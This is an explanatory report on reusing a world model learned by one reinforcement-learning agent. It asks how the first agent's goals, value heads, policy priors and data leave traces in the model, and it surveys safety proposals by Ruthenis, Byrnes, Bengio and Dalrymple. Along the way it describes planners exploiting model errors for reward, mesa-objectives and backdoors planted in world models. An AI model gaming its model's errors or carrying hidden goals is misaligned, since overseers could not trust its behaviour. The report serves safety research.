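# Is it safe to reuse a world model that another agent learned?

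## What is a world model, and how does one agent come to use another's?

A world model is a learned predictor of what happens next, given the current situation and an action. Artificial intelligence researchers build world models so that a machine can predict the result of an action before taking it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943, before the field existed, that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could test alternatives there and pick the best. In the 1960s, programmers wrote such models by hand for toy worlds of blocks on a table, but could not scale them up. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from experience.

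*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an early design by Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Because the module is separate from the controller, someone can attach it to a different controller. In this report, the first agent is the one whose training produced the world model, and the new agent is the one that later plans or trains with it. Carry-over is any effect that the first agent's goals or behaviour have on the new agent through the world model. It might be a trace of the first agent's goal, a bias from the way that agent behaved, or a prediction that steers any agent that relies on it.

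People use the term "world model" loosely. Zidan and colleagues note that in model-based reinforcement learning it often means a predictor of the next state together with a predictor of reward, while elsewhere it means a general-purpose simulator. The difference matters because a world model that includes a reward predictor already contains part of the first agent's goal.

### A robot in a warehouse

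For a robot that carries parcels along an aisle to a packing station, the state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: where the robot is, what it carries, and how much charge it has left. An action is something the robot can do, such as driving forward one cell. The reward is the number that the training process gives the robot for each step, say 1 for reaching the station with a parcel and 0 otherwise, and these numbers define its task. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

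The transition kernel, P(s'|s,a), gives the true probability of each next state s', given a state s and an action a. On a slippery floor, for example, "forward" might move the robot one cell with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1.

A value function estimates the total future reward from a state under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less; here, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Under the policy "always drive forward", the value v of the cell next to the station satisfies v = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × v, which gives about 0.99. The same calculation gives about 0.88 for the cell one step further back.

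Suppose a new robot in the aisle has to reach a charging point at the opposite end. Its reward is different, so its best policy and its values are different too. The cell worth 0.99 to the parcel robot is about the worst place the charging robot could be. But the floor is as slippery as before, and P(s'|s,a) doesn't include reward, so the same kernel applies to both robots. If a world model were just a copy of that kernel, there would be little risk in reusing it. Real world models, however, learn from a finite record of what some agent did, and they usually contain more than an estimate of P.

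### Learning to predict what follows an action

A real robot has a camera picture, not the state itself, so it has to work from its history of observations and actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the training data as triples of the history so far, the action taken, and the observation that came next. The network gives a probability to each possible next observation. Training adjusts its weights to make the observations that did follow more probable, by maximising the sum of log p(next observation | history, action) over all the triples. Nobody has to label the data, because the next frame is the right answer. From a log of 100,000 "forward" commands on the slippery floor, about 10,000 of which failed to move the robot, the network should learn probabilities close to the kernel's 0.9 for moving and 0.1 for staying put.

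Zhu leaves the task out of these triples, assuming that once the action is fixed, the task doesn't affect what happens next. That is a fair assumption about a physical floor, but less obviously fair about a network trained only on one robot's logs.

Predicting whole images takes a lot of computation, and most pixels are irrelevant to any decision. Many systems therefore use an encoder, which compresses the observations into a short list of numbers (a latent state), and predict the next latent state instead. As Zhu points out, an encoder that maps every observation to the same constant makes the predictions perfect but useless. Designers must therefore add a requirement that forces information into the latent state, such as reconstructing the image, predicting reward or value, or spreading the latent states out in a prescribed way. The choice matters for reuse because training a network to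 predict the parcel robot's rewards pushes it to represent whatever parcels depend on, but not chargers.

### Planning, imagination and testing

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using a world model in decision-making: planning with it, training a policy on what it generates, and evaluating other policies in it.

A planner tries out action sequences in the world model and picks the one that scores best. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a system for continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated dog or a robot arm. At each step, its planner samples many action sequences from a bell curve, runs each through the world model and scores the results. It then shifts the curve towards the sequences that scored well and repeats the process. The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then plans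 again from the next observation.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans by building a tree of hypothetical moves. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of the games built in, without being given the rules. In Go, its learned model still worked well in ten-second searches, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the benefit of searching longer leveled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

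An agent that plans keeps using the world model for as long as it operates. Its planner searches for actions with high predicted scores, and some of those scores come from the model's mistakes. When a planner or policy gains predicted reward from the model's errors, this is usually called model exploitation. A new agent with a new goal searches in directions that the first agent's planner had no reason to try, so it may well run into errors that never affected the first agent.

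The second use is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states that the world model predicts. The standard example is DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of its kind. Starting from a recorded situation, the world model and a policy network (the actor) together generate imagined states, actions and rewards for up to 16 steps. A value network (the critic) learns to estimate the return (the discounted total of rewards), and the actor learns to choose actions that raise it. The actor then acts in the real environment without lookahead. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

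Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a world model's imagined experience can keep the biases it picked up there, even if it never queries the model again. Deleting a suspect world model after training therefore does not undo its influence. Imagined rollouts also need a source of rewards. Zhu names two, a learned reward predictor and a separate judge such as a vision-language model, so the new agent's engineers either inherit the old reward predictor or supply their own scorer.

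For evaluation, engineers run candidate policies through the world model to compare them or find situations in which they fail, before letting any of them onto the warehouse floor. Wang and colleagues say that the value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is from the system being tested and whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. If engineers use the same world model for training and testing, an error that the policy learned to exploit will show up in the test as a success.

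### What changes hands

Someone who reuses another agent's "world model" generally receives several networks that were trained together, and the design determines which ones. The reward-free predictor in the last column below is the simplest latent design that Zhu describes, and it has only an encoder and dynamics.

| Part | What it computes | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | MuZero | Reward-free predictor |
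|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Internal state, from observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamics | Next internal state, given an action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward head | Reward for a step | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the dynamics function | No |
| Episode-end predictor | Whether the episode continues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Terminal value | Future reward from the point where a plan stops | In a separate critic | Yes | Yes | No |
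| Proposal policy | Actions worth trying | In a separate actor | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the encoder and the dynamics correspond to anything in the transition kernel. The reward head clearly belongs to the first agent's task, so an engineer who gives the new agent a different task will probably remember to replace it, but the other parts are easier to overlook.

The terminal value needs the most attention. A planner looks only a few steps ahead, so TD-MPC2 adds up the predicted rewards over H steps and then adds γ^H × Q, where γ is the discount and Q is a learned estimate of later rewards. Suppose an engineer gives the charging robot this planner with a new reward head but keeps the old Q. With a three-step plan and a discount of 0.9, Q has a weight of 0.73 in the score. If the charger is more than three steps away, the new reward is zero for every plan, so the choice between plans depends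 only on the old Q, and the robot drives to the packing station. TD-MPC2 also trains Q assuming that its own proposal policy will choose the later actions, so Q reflects the first agent's behavior as well as its goal.

The episode-end predictor may reflect the first agent's task rather than the environment. If the parcel robot's episodes ended on delivery, the predictor will have learned that episodes end at the packing station. DreamerV3's formula for the return multiplies everything after the current step by the continuation flag, so a new agent trained in this model would count no rewards beyond the station, even if its own route continued past it. MuZero has no episode-end predictor. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and its value network learns to output a constant value there, so the value function holds the same information.

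How much an old proposal policy matters depends on the planner. In TD-MPC2, the policy supplies only a fraction of the candidate sequences and the planner samples the rest from the bell curve, so poor suggestions mostly waste computation. MuZero's search multiplies its bonus for trying a rarely tried action by the probability that the policy gives that action. Schrittwieser and colleagues observe that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. If a new agent with different needs reuses the policy, its search could almost never try a move that the first agent never made.

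Leaving parts behind is easiest with DreamerV3, because its actor and critic are separate networks. It also has a decoder, which turns internal states back into pictures that a person can inspect; TD-MPC2 and MuZero have none. But DreamerV3's reward head is trained jointly with its encoder and dynamics, so discarding the head later does not undo its effect on them. MuZero is the hardest case because it is trained for value equivalence, which means the model must produce the right values for the task but can otherwise differ from the environment. Its internal state need not match the real state at all. An engineer could fit a charging reward to that state and find that it holds no information about the charger.

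In theory, the reward-free predictor is the cleanest model to hand over, because no part of it was trained on reward. The new agent's engineers encode an image of the goal, such as a photograph of the charging bay, and the planner searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state as close as possible to that encoding. But the model still learned from somebody's data, and that data shaped the latent space in which the planner measures distance to the goal.

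### How reuse happens now

The most direct way to reuse a world model is to load a published checkpoint, which is a saved set of network weights. Hansen and colleagues released more than 300 checkpoints for TD-MPC2, 12 of which cover many tasks at once. To test reuse, they trained an agent with 19 million parameters on 70 simulated control tasks, then continued its training separately on each of 10 new tasks. After 20,000 steps in the new environment, it did about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch.

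The result is good evidence that something useful transfers, but not much evidence about carry-over, because Hansen and colleagues passed on the whole agent, including its value function and proposal policy, and measured only the score on the new task. They found that the network's internal labels for tasks cluster more by dynamics (the same body, the same objects) than by objective. This is mildly reassuring, although the only evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot of the labels. In 2023 they called fine-tuning world models to new tasks "very much an open research problem." *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and still lists multi-task transfer as an open problem.

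A world model may also be learned from many agents' data instead of a single first agent's. For their largest experiment, Hansen and colleagues trained one model on 545 million recorded transitions pooled from 240 agents, each of which had learned one task. The behaviour policy, meaning the policy that gathered the data, was therefore a mixture of the 240 agents' policies at every stage of learning, from random to expert.

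Generative simulators go further by producing video of a world that responds to actions, and many different agents can train in the same one. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a way to generate playable 3D environments, each from a single image, for training and evaluating agents. Its successor, Genie 3, reached subscribers in the United States through Google's *Project Genie*. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. It has real-time interaction, sound and steering by Google's Gemini models. Google opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026).

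The chip maker NVIDIA distributes its Cosmos models differently, as weights that anyone can download. In June, PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026) described Cosmos 3 as a way to replace costly real-world data for robots and vehicles with synthetic environments. On 5 November, NVIDIA (2026) added open models for interactive simulation. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that there are four checkpoints of 16 billion parameters each, which developers can train further on their own sensor layouts and camera positions. One of them, Sim-Bimanual, predicts video frames directly from 59 robot joint values. Another, Sim-Transfer, generates only the camera picture and uses a conventional physics simulator for contacts and depth.

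O'Shei considers the Sim-Transfer arrangement far more reliable than purely learned video for checking robot policies, because small physical errors in such video compound from frame to frame. The arrangement should also leave less room for carry-over in the dynamics, since engineers wrote them and no agent's behaviour shaped them. O'Shei leaves open whether policies trained on these rollouts work on real hardware.

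The first agent is not obvious in models like these. Zhu notes that the original Genie learned its own representation of actions from unlabelled video. The people and machines in the recordings fill the first agent's role, and the model learned to predict, among other things, what they tended to do next.

A language model can also simulate the environment. Given a description of a web page and a proposed click, it writes what the next page would show. Zhu lists WebDreamer and WebWorld among the systems that use a separate simulator this way.

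In all these cases, carry-over can happen in three ways. The training objective may have made the network keep only what mattered for the first agent's task. The data may have made its predictions good where the first agent (or the people on film) usually went, and guesswork elsewhere. The predictions themselves may also steer the new agent towards certain behaviour, either because the model learned to make such predictions or because someone planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

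## Why keep a world model and discard the agent that learned it?

The usual reason is that a new agent that starts from a trained model needs less experience of its own, as the fine-tuning test of TD-MPC2 suggested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives a reason for keeping the world model in particular. It argues that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it, such as which move to play next. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. A computer that has the rules can generate unlimited practice games, so a ready-made world model mostly saves real-world data. The charging robot in the warehouse would need fewer hours on the floor, though training its policy might take as much computing as before.

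Some safety researchers would discard the agent because it may have picked up goals in training that nobody intended, and its knowledge of the world might be the only part worth keeping.

### Ruthenis's proposal

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of what agents are and how they reason, made this case in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay online by February 2023. He argues that being able to read and edit the world model of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough to make it safe, even if researchers could not read its plans or values.

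People care about abstract things, but a training process can only reward what it measures. A warehouse operator wants the parcel to be at the packing station. If the robot is rewarded whenever a scanner reads a label, it may learn to get labels scanned rather than deliver parcels. With a readable world model, the operator could find the model's concept of where the parcel is and base the reward on that.

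Ruthenis sees several ways to go on from there. Developers could fine-tune the existing agent to aim at the right concept. They could instead discard everything except the interpreted world model and train a new policy over it. With a better theory of agency, they might even write a general search procedure by hand and run it on the model. Fine-tuning leaves the old agent's goals in place to interfere. A new policy, he writes, would not be "led astray by any values/mesa-objectives" that the first agent had formed. (A mesa-objective is a goal that a system acquires in training without anyone having specified it.)

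Discarding the agent leaves no policy to gather experience, so the model's knowledge stays as it was at extraction unless engineers build a way to extend it. Ruthenis doesn't expect that to be very hard. One commenter on the essay described a similar plan, in which the new policy would know the world only through simulations in a model that people understood. The commenter thought that fine-tuning the old agent was "much more hopeless."

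### Is there a separate module to keep?

All of this assumes that the AGI has a world model that someone can extract. DreamerV3's designers built its world model as a separate network. In a large network that learned everything together, an extractable world model would have to form by itself, and Ruthenis gives several reasons to expect that it would.

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts, such as "tree", efficient summaries of a great deal of detail. Different learners should therefore arrive at much the same concepts, including ones that people recognise.

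Another reason is that the world model may be easier to interpret than the rest of the agent. Ruthenis expects complex, specialised systems that work together to develop a stable format for communicating. A planner and a large collection of learned habits all have to look up concepts in the world model, so those concepts should share an encoding. Researchers who worked out that encoding could use it to read the whole model. He sees no similar pressure on the habits and goals themselves. Their inputs and outputs have to fit the rest of the system, but their internal structure can be messy.

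He also argues that an advanced agent will need one world model rather than many small ones. Suppose an AI plays chess against people and also argues with them. If the two activities never affect each other, it can learn a separate model for each. But if its opponent can talk during the match, the AI might start a heated argument to distract him from the board. To plan this, it needs to connect what it knows about arguments with what it knows about chess.

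Ruthenis concedes that language models did not look like this. A technique called ROME lets researchers edit single facts inside them. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model writing about the tower places it in Rome. But the model doesn't mention the tower when it writes about Rome, though it should if it kept its facts about Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese don't spread to particular cheeses either.

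He considers three explanations: that researchers have failed to find a unified model that already exists, that one forms only at a higher level of ability, or that training doesn't favour one at all. He is "pretty sure" the answer is some mix of the first two. That may be right, but the support for it is theoretical, and the edits are what one would expect if no unified model existed. The alternative he describes, small models scattered through the agent and specialised for particular habits, would be bad for reuse, because an engineer who tried to extract the world model would probably leave some of the knowledge behind or take part of the agent with it.

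Even a world model cleanly separated from its agent wouldn't be neutral. In Ruthenis's example, an AI learning to drive would discard data about planes overhead, because no driving decision depends on them, but would learn to notice heavy clouds, which often mean rain. Another commenter objected that the concepts in a world model depend on how developers train the AI, so searching a finished model for good goals may fail. Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the kinds of abstraction it had a use for, though he still expected the model to contain usable targets. If AIs do learn this selectively, the first agent's goals would affect what its model leaves out, even if every statement in the model were true.

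### Building a model without a first agent

In 2025, Ruthenis proposed building a world model without the first agent. His *Research Agenda* aims for a standalone model that is powerful enough to yield knowledge such as a method for interpreting neural networks, and is written in symbols that a person could learn to follow.

Ruthenis's method is compression. He argues that the shortest lossless description of a large, varied dataset would have to use every regularity in it and state each one only once. For example, whatever is true of all trees would appear under "tree", and the entry for oaks would hold only what is special to oaks. To keep the result readable, he would measure its length in a language that people already understand, such as Python. The compression process might find a better language, but would first have to define it in Python. The shortest definition should be a chain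 of simple steps that a reader can follow. A neural network would make a long definition, because every parameter would add to the length.

He divides the work into three problems. The first is learning an abstraction from many examples of its parts, which he thinks is highly tractable. The second is recognising a known abstraction in different data, which he calls "truesight" and which still lacks a formal statement. The third is cutting raw data into comparable samples so that the learning can start, and he had only preliminary ideas for this. He guessed that the whole project would take three to five years.

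Several commenters thought this far too optimistic. One said it would need a revolution in program induction, the field that tries to generate programs automatically from data. Another cited a 2006 result by Shane Legg that more powerful predictors must also be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people still find their way around it. A third commenter accepted that a readable model would contain a lot of new knowledge but doubted it could compete. His wild guess was that a readable world model from GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

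### Does a good model need someone who wants something?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Research Agenda*. He thinks building a good world model requires an agent. There are effectively infinitely many things to find out. Someone who cared enough about wrinkled shirts could look for theorems in the crease patterns, or test whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool wrinkles. There are even more possible inventions. He argues that the agent has to want something, because its wants make some information more valuable and so guide what it studies.

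If he is right, every good world model has some carry-over, because some agent's interests determined which parts of the world the model covers well.

Ruthenis replied that people can control what the process studies by choosing the data, for example by assembling a dataset about the one phenomenon they want to understand. They could also leave out data about agents, since he considers agents inside a model dangerous. As for inventions, he pointed out that people don't store every concept they could form. Hardly anyone has thought about a triangular lightbulb, but anyone can form the idea when asked. A powerful enough world model should also allow new concepts to be built from the ones it stores. If choosing the right combination takes agency, a human operator who understands the model can make the choice.

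These replies concede that somebody's wants still shape the model, although they are now the wants of a person who can explain them, which is an advantage over an agent whose goals nobody can read. The replies are weakest on experiments, because choosing among existing data doesn't produce new data. If no dataset records what the sheep ate, someone has to decide that the question is worth asking and then feed the sheep to find out.

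### Byrnes on where the values are

Although Byrnes thinks that wants must guide the learning, he doesn't think they are stored in the world model. The AGI in *My AGI Threat Model* has a world model for prediction and a separate value function for evaluation. Byrnes describes the human brain similarly in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. A "thought generator" settles on a thought, and a learned value function estimates how good or bad it is. The brainstem then accepts the estimate or overrides it, for instance when the person has just stubbed a toe. He places the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a separate structure deeper in the brain.

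Byrnes made the point about cortex and striatum in reply to someone who treated values as a latent variable (something the mind estimates but never observes) in the mind's own model of reward. He asked how the brain would attach decision-making to that variable rather than another, and what would happen if the world model contained nothing that looked like a value function.

Ruthenis accepts that a world model can include a description of the agent's values, as an adult human's usually does. But the description is not the value function, just as a person's mental picture of her arm is not her arm. On this account, a new agent could receive a full description of the first agent's goals and still not share them. Ruthenis had considered using such a description as a manual for the rest of an AI's mind, but he advised against relying on it.

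A trained network may only partly separate its world model from its value function. In a discussion of an architecture by Yann LeCun, Byrnes argued that it matters a lot to keep the two in separate data structures. Even if each were an unreadable mass of numbers, engineers would know where it was, what it did and how training updated it. A skeptic thought the labels were misleading, expecting the networks that choose and evaluate actions to contain their own specialised world models. The skeptic also warned that information about values and plans can leak into the main model unless designers prevent it. DreamerV3 supports both views, since its value network is easy to remove but reward also shaped its encoder.

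### Scientist AI

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, resembles the standalone model in that its developers never train an agent. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Canada and Germany promised it up to $300 million in September 2026, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*.

The world model in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* does more than predict the next state. It generates theories, meaning cause-and-effect explanations of the observations, and weights them by Bayes' rule:

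P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, shrinks exponentially as the theory gets longer. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that is ten bits longer must predict the data about a thousand times better to end up equally probable.

A second network, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories explain the warehouse logs equally well, but only one predicts that a certain route ends in a collision. The inference machine should estimate the chance of a collision at about one half. An ordinary network might become fully confident in either theory, and a planner could then find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Averaging should give a new agent some protection against model exploitation, at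 least where the theories disagree.

For the short term, Bengio and his co-authors suggested building the system by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to propose explanations. The system would presumably keep some of what that model had learned in earlier training. For the long term, they suggested training the system from scratch on the Bayesian objective, to avoid the risks of reinforcement learning and the tendency to imitate people. As of 2025, researchers had used such methods only on narrow subjects with short theories.

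Even a model trained from scratch learns from data that people wrote for their own purposes. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) deal with this by separating claims from facts before training. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement on a certain date but leaves open whether the product is safe. The Predictor (the trained network) should then learn to explain human goals rather than copy them.

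Training must also be unaffected by what happens after someone uses a prediction, so each update depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior. Bengio and colleagues put any agency in separate code that people can audit, and they use the Predictor to check it. The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above those of giving no answer. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and no training signal pushes it to do so.

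Much depends on those assumptions. The paper gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and someone could still make the Predictor part of an agent. The 2025 paper had already described how a user could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carrying out the answers. The goal then comes from the user, so it isn't carry-over, but a harmless model can still become part of a harmful agent.

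### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) uses a world model to check an AI rather than replace it. In its framework, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier looks for a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The framework leaves open who builds the model, which could be a network trained on data or a set of equations that human experts have written or audited.

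*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the specification is a weak point because nobody can list every unacceptable outcome. Scientist AI would instead block an action if a violation were too likely under any plausible reading of the specification.

Who builds the world model matters more when a verifier relies on it than in the other designs. Ruthenis's extraction plan needs an agent that learned the truth for its own purposes and people who can read what it learned. Scientist AI needs a training objective that works as intended and text that someone has sorted correctly. In both, a mistake in the model may still show up when the new system acts. A verifier, however, checks the AI against the model before the AI acts. If the model came from the AI under test, or from an earlier agent with the same blind spots, the robot could drive into a shelf despite a valid proof.

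## Does the training objective build the first agent's goals into the model?

An agent's blind spots can enter its world model through the training objective. A network has limited capacity, and training doesn't penalize it for leaving out features of the environment that don't affect any term in the loss.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, write the loss for a model of the DreamerV3 type as a weighted sum, added up over time steps:

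L = β_rec L_rec + β_pred L_pred + β_dyn L_dyn + β_rep L_rep

L_rec measures the network's error in reconstructing the camera picture. L_pred measures its errors in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. The last two terms, L_dyn and L_rep, penalise the gap between the latent state that the dynamics predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the next picture. L_dyn corrects the prediction, and L_rep corrects the encoder. In the warehouse, representing a parcel lowers both L_rec and L_pred, while representing a bystander lowers only L_rec.

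He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's loss has three terms for each imagined step. The predicted reward should match the real one, the predicted policy should match how often the search tried each action, and the predicted value should match the real rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. No term requires the model to predict the picture, so it can leave out a bystander who doesn't affect the reward, policy or value.

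### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give the exact condition under which a model may leave something out. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns numbers to states and computes an update of it under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γ v(S') ]

Here π chooses the action A, the transition kernel gives the next state S', and γ is the discount factor. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, so it has its own operator, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

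The model can therefore predict the wrong next states, as long as the average of v over them is right. How wrong it can be depends on the two sets. Many different models may meet this condition if V contains a few functions, but only an exact model of the environment meets it if V contains every possible function.

Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 for a delivery and nothing for anything else, with no discounting. It drives up to a corridor that has a person in it half the time. People step aside, so the robot delivers whether or not the corridor is empty, and both states are worth 10. One step earlier, the true Bellman update is 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. A model that leaves out people and always predicts an empty corridor also gives 0 + 10 = 10, so it passes the test for this policy and this value function.

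A new agent takes over the model, whose encoder merges the two corridors into one latent state. This agent also earns 10 for a delivery, but it loses 50 for driving past a person and 5 for taking a detour, so it should take the detour only when someone is there. If an engineer fits a new reward head to recorded examples, the head predicts a single reward of −25, the average of −50 and 0, for driving through the merged corridor. Driving through then scores 10 − 25 = −15 and the detour scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot always takes the detour. If the penalty were 8 instead of 50, driving through would score 6, and the robot would always drive through, even when someone is there. No setting of the reward head can make the robot's choice depend on whether a person is there.

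The merger depends on which policies Π contains. A policy that turns back whenever it meets someone would deliver only half the time, so its true value is 5, but the model without people would predict 10. A model trained on such policies would have to keep track of people, and training for many goals at once would have a similar effect. The merger would also fail if people slowed the robot down. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step of delay would reduce the value from 10 to 9, so the two corridors would no longer have the same value.

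All this is an advantage for the first agent. Grimm and colleagues define a looser condition, proper value equivalence, which requires only that the model give each policy in Π its true value function. They prove that if a model meets this condition for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They also prove that if part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy in Π, the model can give that part any dynamics and still meet the condition. Both results hold for one fixed reward. The model can omit such details but doesn't have to, so a particular network trained this way might still represent people.

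### Missing information and inherited goals

The corridor model fails the new agent because it lacks information, not because anything in it favours deliveries. The new agent inherits the old goal when some component still scores or proposes actions according to the old task, as the old Q did when it sent the charging robot to the packing station.

An inherited goal and missing information can lead to the same behavior. If a robot drives past people, its model may not represent people, or an old value function may outweigh the new penalty. An engineer can remove an inherited goal by replacing the component that holds it. But even replacing every head won't restore missing information. That requires further training of the encoder and dynamics on observations that show people.

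An engineer could tell the two apart in the charging robot by moving the packing station. If the robot changes course towards the station, some part of the system is still scoring deliveries. If it wanders without finding the charger, the model more likely lacks information.

### Which designs are most exposed

The table orders four designs from the least exposed to the first agent's reward to the most.

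| Design | What trains the encoder and dynamics | What deleting the reward head removes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free prediction | Next latent state | Nothing, since it has no reward head | The influence of the data |
| DreamerV3 | Pictures, next latent state, reward, episode end | Reward predictions | Latent states that reward helped to shape; the episode-end predictor |
| TD-MPC2 | Next latent state, reward, value | Reward predictions | Latent states that reward and value helped to shape; Q and the proposal policy |
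| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | The reward output of the dynamics function | Latent states that had to support only those three predictions; the value and policy outputs |

Even training without a reward can restrict which goals a new agent can have. The method in *TD-JEPA* (2025) learns features without a reward and receives the reward at test time. It projects that reward onto its features, finding the closest reward they can express. If no feature distinguishes an occupied corridor from an empty one, the projection loses any penalty for driving past people.

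DreamerV3's image reconstruction loss gives some protection, because a network can't reconstruct a person it hasn't represented. The protection is weaker for small things, since a distant person covers few pixels and leaving them out adds little to the loss.

Tamassia and colleagues describe the latent states of both MuZero and TD-MPC2 as fully dependent on reward, and Dreamer's as partly dependent. TD-MPC2 may be less influenced by the first agent's goals than MuZero, because its dynamics network must also predict its encoder's next output. However, the prediction only has to match that output, which is easier if the encoder leaves out information about people.

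In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy heads, froze its dynamics, and planned with the dynamics alone on three simple simulated tasks: Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, a small jointed arm. They also measured how well each model's predicted latent states matched the ones its encoder later computed from the real observations.

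The stripped model did as well as the complete agent where its predictions were accurate, including in the versions that received positions and velocities directly. The versions that learned Pendulum and CartPole from pixels had almost no predictive accuracy, and their scores fell sharply without the heads. The complete agents had scored well only because the task-trained heads compensated for inaccurate dynamics. An engineer who judged those models by the first agent's scores would have greatly overestimated them.

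The planner in this test pursued the original tasks, so the test doesn't show how well the stripped model would serve a new goal. Less exposure to reward also doesn't guarantee a better model. In the same study, LeWM was trained without reward, and its rollouts were too inaccurate for its planner to do well. One common fault was poor estimation of velocity from images, which has no obvious connection to anyone's goals.

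### MuZero's model and unfamiliar policies

He et al. (2023) studied MuZero, the design most susceptible to building the first agent's goals into its model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then took states from each agent's play, chose sequences of actions, and compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the game gave.

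When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered their data.

He and colleagues next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error grew as the sequences became less likely. Models saved early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was clear in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and less clear in Breakout.

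To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates in the search with random play inside the model. They ran the search both with guidance from the agent's policy network and with every action weighted equally, which they called free search. Free search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than the same search using the real game, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They concluded that the policy network saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

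Discarding the old policy network to free the search from the first agent's habits would therefore send the search to states where the model is unreliable.

The study never changed the reward, so its relevance to new goals is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a new goal usually requires actions that the first agent rarely took. The study also can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data, because unlikely actions are also rare in the training data. He and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to methods with additional losses, and suggest that image reconstruction might generalise better when data is scarce.

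Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up which found that, for a family of losses including MuZero's, the model with the lowest training loss is not, in general, the one with the lowest error in the values. The survey adds that training a model purely on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy changes.

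### Moving a model to a new task

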